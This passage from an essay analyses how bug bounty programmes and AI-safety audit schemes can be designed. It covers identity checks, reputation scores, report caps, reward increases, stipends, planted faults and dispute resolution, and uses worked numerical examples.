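Identity checks make a ban harder to escape. HackerOne, one of the largest bounty platforms, requires everyone to verify their identity before submitting to a programme that pays, and each person can verify only one profile, according to its *ID Verification* page. Verification requires a photo of a physical identity document and is valid for 12 months. Programmes that don't pay for reports remain open to everyone. HackerOne introduced the requirement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ng. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, says in *Verifying Your Identity* that it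 checks identities to reduce low-quality submissions from new or "rotating" accounts.

This could have helped curl's maintainers, since the people they banned came back the next day under new names. Cancelling a cheat's pending payments also works only if the cheat has a single account.

But an identity check doesn't improve a report, and it excludes some honest people. If HackerOne's verification partner doesn't support a person's identity document, that person can't submit to paid programmes, and HackerOne grants no exceptions. Identity checks can also deter testers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who notices a fault in a business partner's system. A sponsor could let these people report without pay, as HackerOne's unpaid programmes do.

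Once each person has only one account, a program can judge testers by their records. Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, accepts reports on HackerOne only from people with a Signal, a score based on how their earlier reports turned out, of at least 1.0 (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since 19 February 2026, newcomers without a score have had to contact the security team through a chat channel instead. Under Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, too many invalid reports can automatically disable a person's account and reduce the payouts for any valid ones.

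A good record works like a deposit because a tester who loses access to a programme also loses future income. Suppose a tester expects to earn another $20,000 from a programme, and each rejected report adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing access. Each rejection then costs the tester $2,000 on average, without the tester paying anything in advance. A newcomer who expects to earn nothing more loses no income this way, so reputation rules have the least effect on people sending mass-produced reports for the first time. A programme can shut newcomers out, as Node.js does, but it will then miss some of their discoveries.

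Testers can also build a good record with easy findings. A tester with an excellent record may withhold a difficult, uncertain case because a rejection would damage that record. The van company could reduce both problems by counting a rejection against a tester only when the report was careless, and by giving less credit for trivial findings. GitHub made a similar change in May 2026, when it began rewarding low-risk findings with merchandise instead of money, according to IT Brew.

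### Apple's limit on open reports

A limit on open reports costs testers no money. Suppose a company allows each person five open reports and takes a month to process each one. A spammer can then send at most 60 reports a year. If one in 2,000 succeeds and pays $10,000, the spammer earns an average of $300 a year. The limit also encourages people to send their best findings first, but a tester with 50 valid findings would need ten months to get them all processed.

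A limit on open reports can delay valid ones, as reportedly happened at Apple. According to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, Apple confirmed to the *Financial Times* that it had capped the number of reports a researcher can have open because it was receiving so many AI-generated claims. A researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days or ask for a higher one. Bynario, an Italian company with a team of seven, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. One of them could have given an attacker full control of a Mac, but the cap initially kept Bynario from reporting it. Apple has since contacted the company.

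Sims writes that the quota blocked five reports, while MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) says that Bynario had sent five that year before it reached the limit. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Bynario's own chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. All three accounts rely on the *Financial Times*, so they don't confirm one another.

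The incident still shows a weakness in such limits: a trivial flaw and a catastrophic one each take up one place. The van company could count only reports waiting for a person, so that a collision its simulator has reproduced automatically would not use up a place until it reached an engineer. The company could also reserve one place in each account for faults that might kill someone, and take it away from testers who misuse it.

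### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

If charges and limits drive away good testers, a sponsor might try to win them back with higher rewards. The best evidence on this comes from *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who work at Google and had access to its internal records.

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most important systems, which it calls Tier 0. It left rewards for Tier 3, the lowest tier, unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July onwards. Their data covered 957 vulnerabilities found by 487 people. They used two other Google programmes that had kept their rewards the same as controls.

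Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the change, an increase of 37%, but the money may not explain all of it. Wang and colleagues estimated a sudden jump of 10 a month in July 2024 after allowing for existing trends, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 28. For Tier 0 alone, they estimated a jump of 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any type of vulnerability.

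Quality improved more than quantity. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month (211%), while the average payment for them rose by 157%. The ratio of these percentages, the *elasticity*, is 1.34, and a value above 1 means that the number of reports grew faster than the pay. For all vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.24. The estimate for Tier 0 was 7.24, but it is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.

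The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but those who joined after July included a small group who found far more than earlier newcomers. Experienced testers also moved towards the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to pay, while people who come across a flaw by accident need only enough to make reporting it worth the trouble.

The study doesn't measure how many worthless reports the higher rewards attracted, though, because it counts only vulnerabilities that Google had confirmed and stripped of duplicates. It also ends before AI tools for writing reports became widespread in 2025. By the threshold formula, if P triples and nothing else changes, a submission becomes profitable at about a third of the previous chance of acceptance. A sponsor that raises its rewards therefore needs a larger deposit or fee to keep out the same reports.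 Jump Crypto introduced its fee along with higher rewards.

### Paying auditors who find nothing

Higher rewards per failure don't help a tester who finds none. Bova et al. (*Both eyes open*, 2024) argue that paying auditors mainly for what they catch can destroy the market for good audits.

The model has a government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and skilled staff. The companies see the auditor's choice and then decide whether to develop their AI safely. Unsafe development is faster, so it makes a company more likely to reach the market first, but it also risks a disaster.

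In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money per audit before any government payment. A careless auditor never catches anyone and breaks even. The government can't tell them apart. It has a payment of 1.2 to offer, and two ways of offering it:

- *Adversarial Incentives* pay the auditor only for catching unsafe companies.
- *Vigilant Incentives* pay every auditor, but take the money back from any auditor that has let an unsafe company through.

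Putting these numbers into the model's formulas gives each auditor's average profit:

| What companies do | Careful auditor, paid per catch | Careless auditor, paid per catch | Careful auditor, paid by default | Careless auditor, paid by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

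The argument depends mostly on companies that behave well only when a careful auditor is watching. If the government pays per catch, a careful auditor makes these companies behave, so it catches nobody and loses 1. Auditors learn not to invest in being careful, and the companies go back to misbehaving. If the government pays by default, the careful auditor makes 0.2, while the careless one has to return the money.

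Bova et al. then let auditors and companies copy more successful competitors and calculated how they would behave in the long run. With pay per catch, almost no auditor invested and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. With pay by default, many but not all auditors invested. When careless auditors catch nobody, the payment works as long as it exceeds the extra cost of being careful.

The table also shows the danger of paying auditors for doing nothing. If companies always act safely, the careless auditor makes 1.2 without doing any work, six times as much as the careful one. In the model, auditors can then become complacent, and some companies return to cutting corners. A very high payment, by contrast, keeps auditors slowing companies down even where the risks are low and society would prefer speed.

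The model isn't based on data from real audits, and some of its assumptions are hard to meet. The government must be able to force companies to hire an auditor. Companies must be able to recognise a careful auditor even though the government can't. Most importantly, the government has to discover unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed, because otherwise it never takes any money back from careless auditors.

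Bova et al. acknowledge that bug bounties differ from this model. Companies set up bounties voluntarily and usually face no punishment for what people find, and better testers generally earn more. Bova et al. expect the problem to return if a regulator starts punishing companies based on bounty results. They also warn that auditors paid per catch may fake or exaggerate findings, especially when companies are as safe as they can be.

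If the company freezes the van's software before the audit, the van can't adapt to a careful tester, so the model's central mechanism doesn't apply. But honest work still pays less as the van improves, so testers may stop looking for the remaining failures even though the company still wants to know about them.

#### Stipends and planted faults

Some sponsors already pay for work that may find nothing. The Firedancer contest offered a pool of up to $1 million and set aside $50,000 for participants even if nobody found a flaw, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Firedancer's $1M Gauntlet* (2026). Divided equally among 162 people, that would be about $309 each, which is closer to a token payment than a wage. The Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes six months of stipends for people doing security work that benefits Ethereum as a whole. The programme was meant for people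 with a proven record, which makes recipients less likely to be idle but doesn't help newcomers.

The van company needs a way to tell a careful search that found nothing from no search at all. It could plant faults in the van's software and see whether the tester finds them. This is a better test than asking for a log of the scenarios the tester ran, because a script can run 10,000 easy ones overnight.

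Suppose a careful audit costs the tester $4,000 and has a 90% chance of finding a planted fault, while a lazy one costs nothing and has a 5% chance. The company pays a fee F only if the tester finds the fault. The careful audit is the better choice if

0.9F − 4,000 > 0.05F,

so F has to be more than about $4,706. At $5,000, a careful tester makes $500 on average and a lazy one $250. The company would still pay extra for real faults, since otherwise the tester could stop as soon as the planted one turned up. It also has to vary the planted faults, or testers will learn to look only for those.

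Taking the fee back later, as Bova et al. propose for auditors, is riskier for honest testers. Even the careful auditors in their model miss 40% of unsafe companies, and Bova et al. note that few auditors would want a business that a single missed failure could ruin. The van company could limit this risk by reclaiming the fee only if the tester had skipped agreed work. If the contract required 200 runs in fog and the tester did none, a later collision in fog would be a good reason to ask for the money back, but not if the tester had done all 200 runs honestly and the fault never appeared.

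### Sponsors that reject valid findings

A sponsor can cheat too. If the van company calls a valid finding infeasible or a duplicate, it learns about the fault and keeps the $10,000. A false claim that the finding is a duplicate is especially hard to disprove, because the tester can't see what other people have reported.

Suppose a wrongly rejected tester gets the decision overturned with probability a, and the company then has to pay the reward, return the deposit and pay a penalty L. If it otherwise keeps the deposit, a wrongful rejection gains it

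(1 − a)(P + d) − aL

on average. With P = $10,000, d = $500 and an even chance of a successful challenge, the penalty has to exceed $10,500 to make cheating unprofitable. If challenges succeed 80% of the time, $2,625 is enough. Part of the penalty may come from testers who hear about the case and leave, but they can leave only if they hear about it.

Many wrongful rejections will be mistakes. HackenProof, another bounty platform for blockchain projects, said in October 2026 that AI handled 70% of its submissions without human help, as Ng reports. It was receiving about 6,100 submissions a month. If 5% of the reports handled by AI were valid and the AI wrongly rejected 5% of those, about eleven honest testers a month would lose their reward with no person having read their report. Both 5% figures are invented, but even a good automatic reviewer will make some mistakes at that volume.

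#### Rules fixed in advance

Published rules can move the burden of proof to the sponsor. In July 2026, before the one-SOL charge, Immunefi's terms for Firedancer's standing bounty barred the Firedancer team from calling a report known or duplicate without "clear and verifiable evidence". If the team had no such evidence, the report counted as valid and could earn a reward.

The spring contest's rules, in Immunefi's *Audit Comp*, denied rewards for problems that the team already knew about but hadn't disclosed. This is reasonable, because the sponsor learns nothing from such a report, but the sponsor could later add any embarrassing finding to its private list. To prevent this, the van company could publish a hash of each entry before the audit starts and reveal any entry it uses to reject a finding. Its entries should also meet the standard it sets for testers, so a note that reads "the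 van sometimes brakes late" shouldn't count as prior knowledge of the brake-controller fault.

Fixed rules take little time or money to apply, and testers can judge their chances before starting work. But they work poorly when something comes up that the sponsor didn't foresee. The Firedancer contest strictly followed its published terms, and under such terms a tester who finds a serious problem of a kind not listed may have no claim to a reward.

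#### Independent judges

An independent judge can deal with unforeseen cases, but if the van company chooses and pays the judge, one who often rules against it may not get hired again. The company and the testers could instead agree on a list of judges before the audit and assign them to cases at random. The company should put the reward money in escrow, an account held by a third party, so that it can't delay payment after losing.

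*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which reviewers stake their own money when they vote on whether a *skill*, a package of instructions and tools added to an AI agent, is safe. Reviewers lose money if they vote against the consensus or if the system later overturns their vote. In tests, accuracy stayed stable with 20% to 40% of reviewers colluding. Shen and colleagues also conclude from a mathematical analysis and a simulation that honest reviewing pays best in the long run, but they assume that honest reviewers, weighted by reputation, are always in the majority.

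If used for payouts, this could discourage reviewers from accepting unusual findings. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a strange report is valid but expects most of the others to reject it. A reviewer who votes honestly will probably lose the stake, unless a later decision overturns the majority. Penalising only votes that later evidence, such as a test on a closed track, proves wrong would remove this pressure. But the penalties would have to wait for that evidence, and for many findings nobody will ever collect it.

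#### Appeals

Appeals cost less than sending every finding to an independent judge, because most testers accept most decisions. But free appeals invite abuse. At Turso, bots asked for manual reviews of submissions it had closed automatically. The van company could charge a deposit for each appeal and return it if the tester wins. With a $10,000 reward, a $200 deposit and $50 worth of time, appealing pays if the chance of winning is above about 2.5%. A deposit of that size discourages automated appeals but still leaves a tester with a reasonable case plenty to gain.

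The student who struggled to find $500 for the first deposit may not have another $200 to appeal. The company could give testers without the money one free appeal, and another each time they win. It should also pay the tester's costs when it loses, since otherwise a tester who spends $1,000 proving that a $1,000 finding is valid gains nothing.
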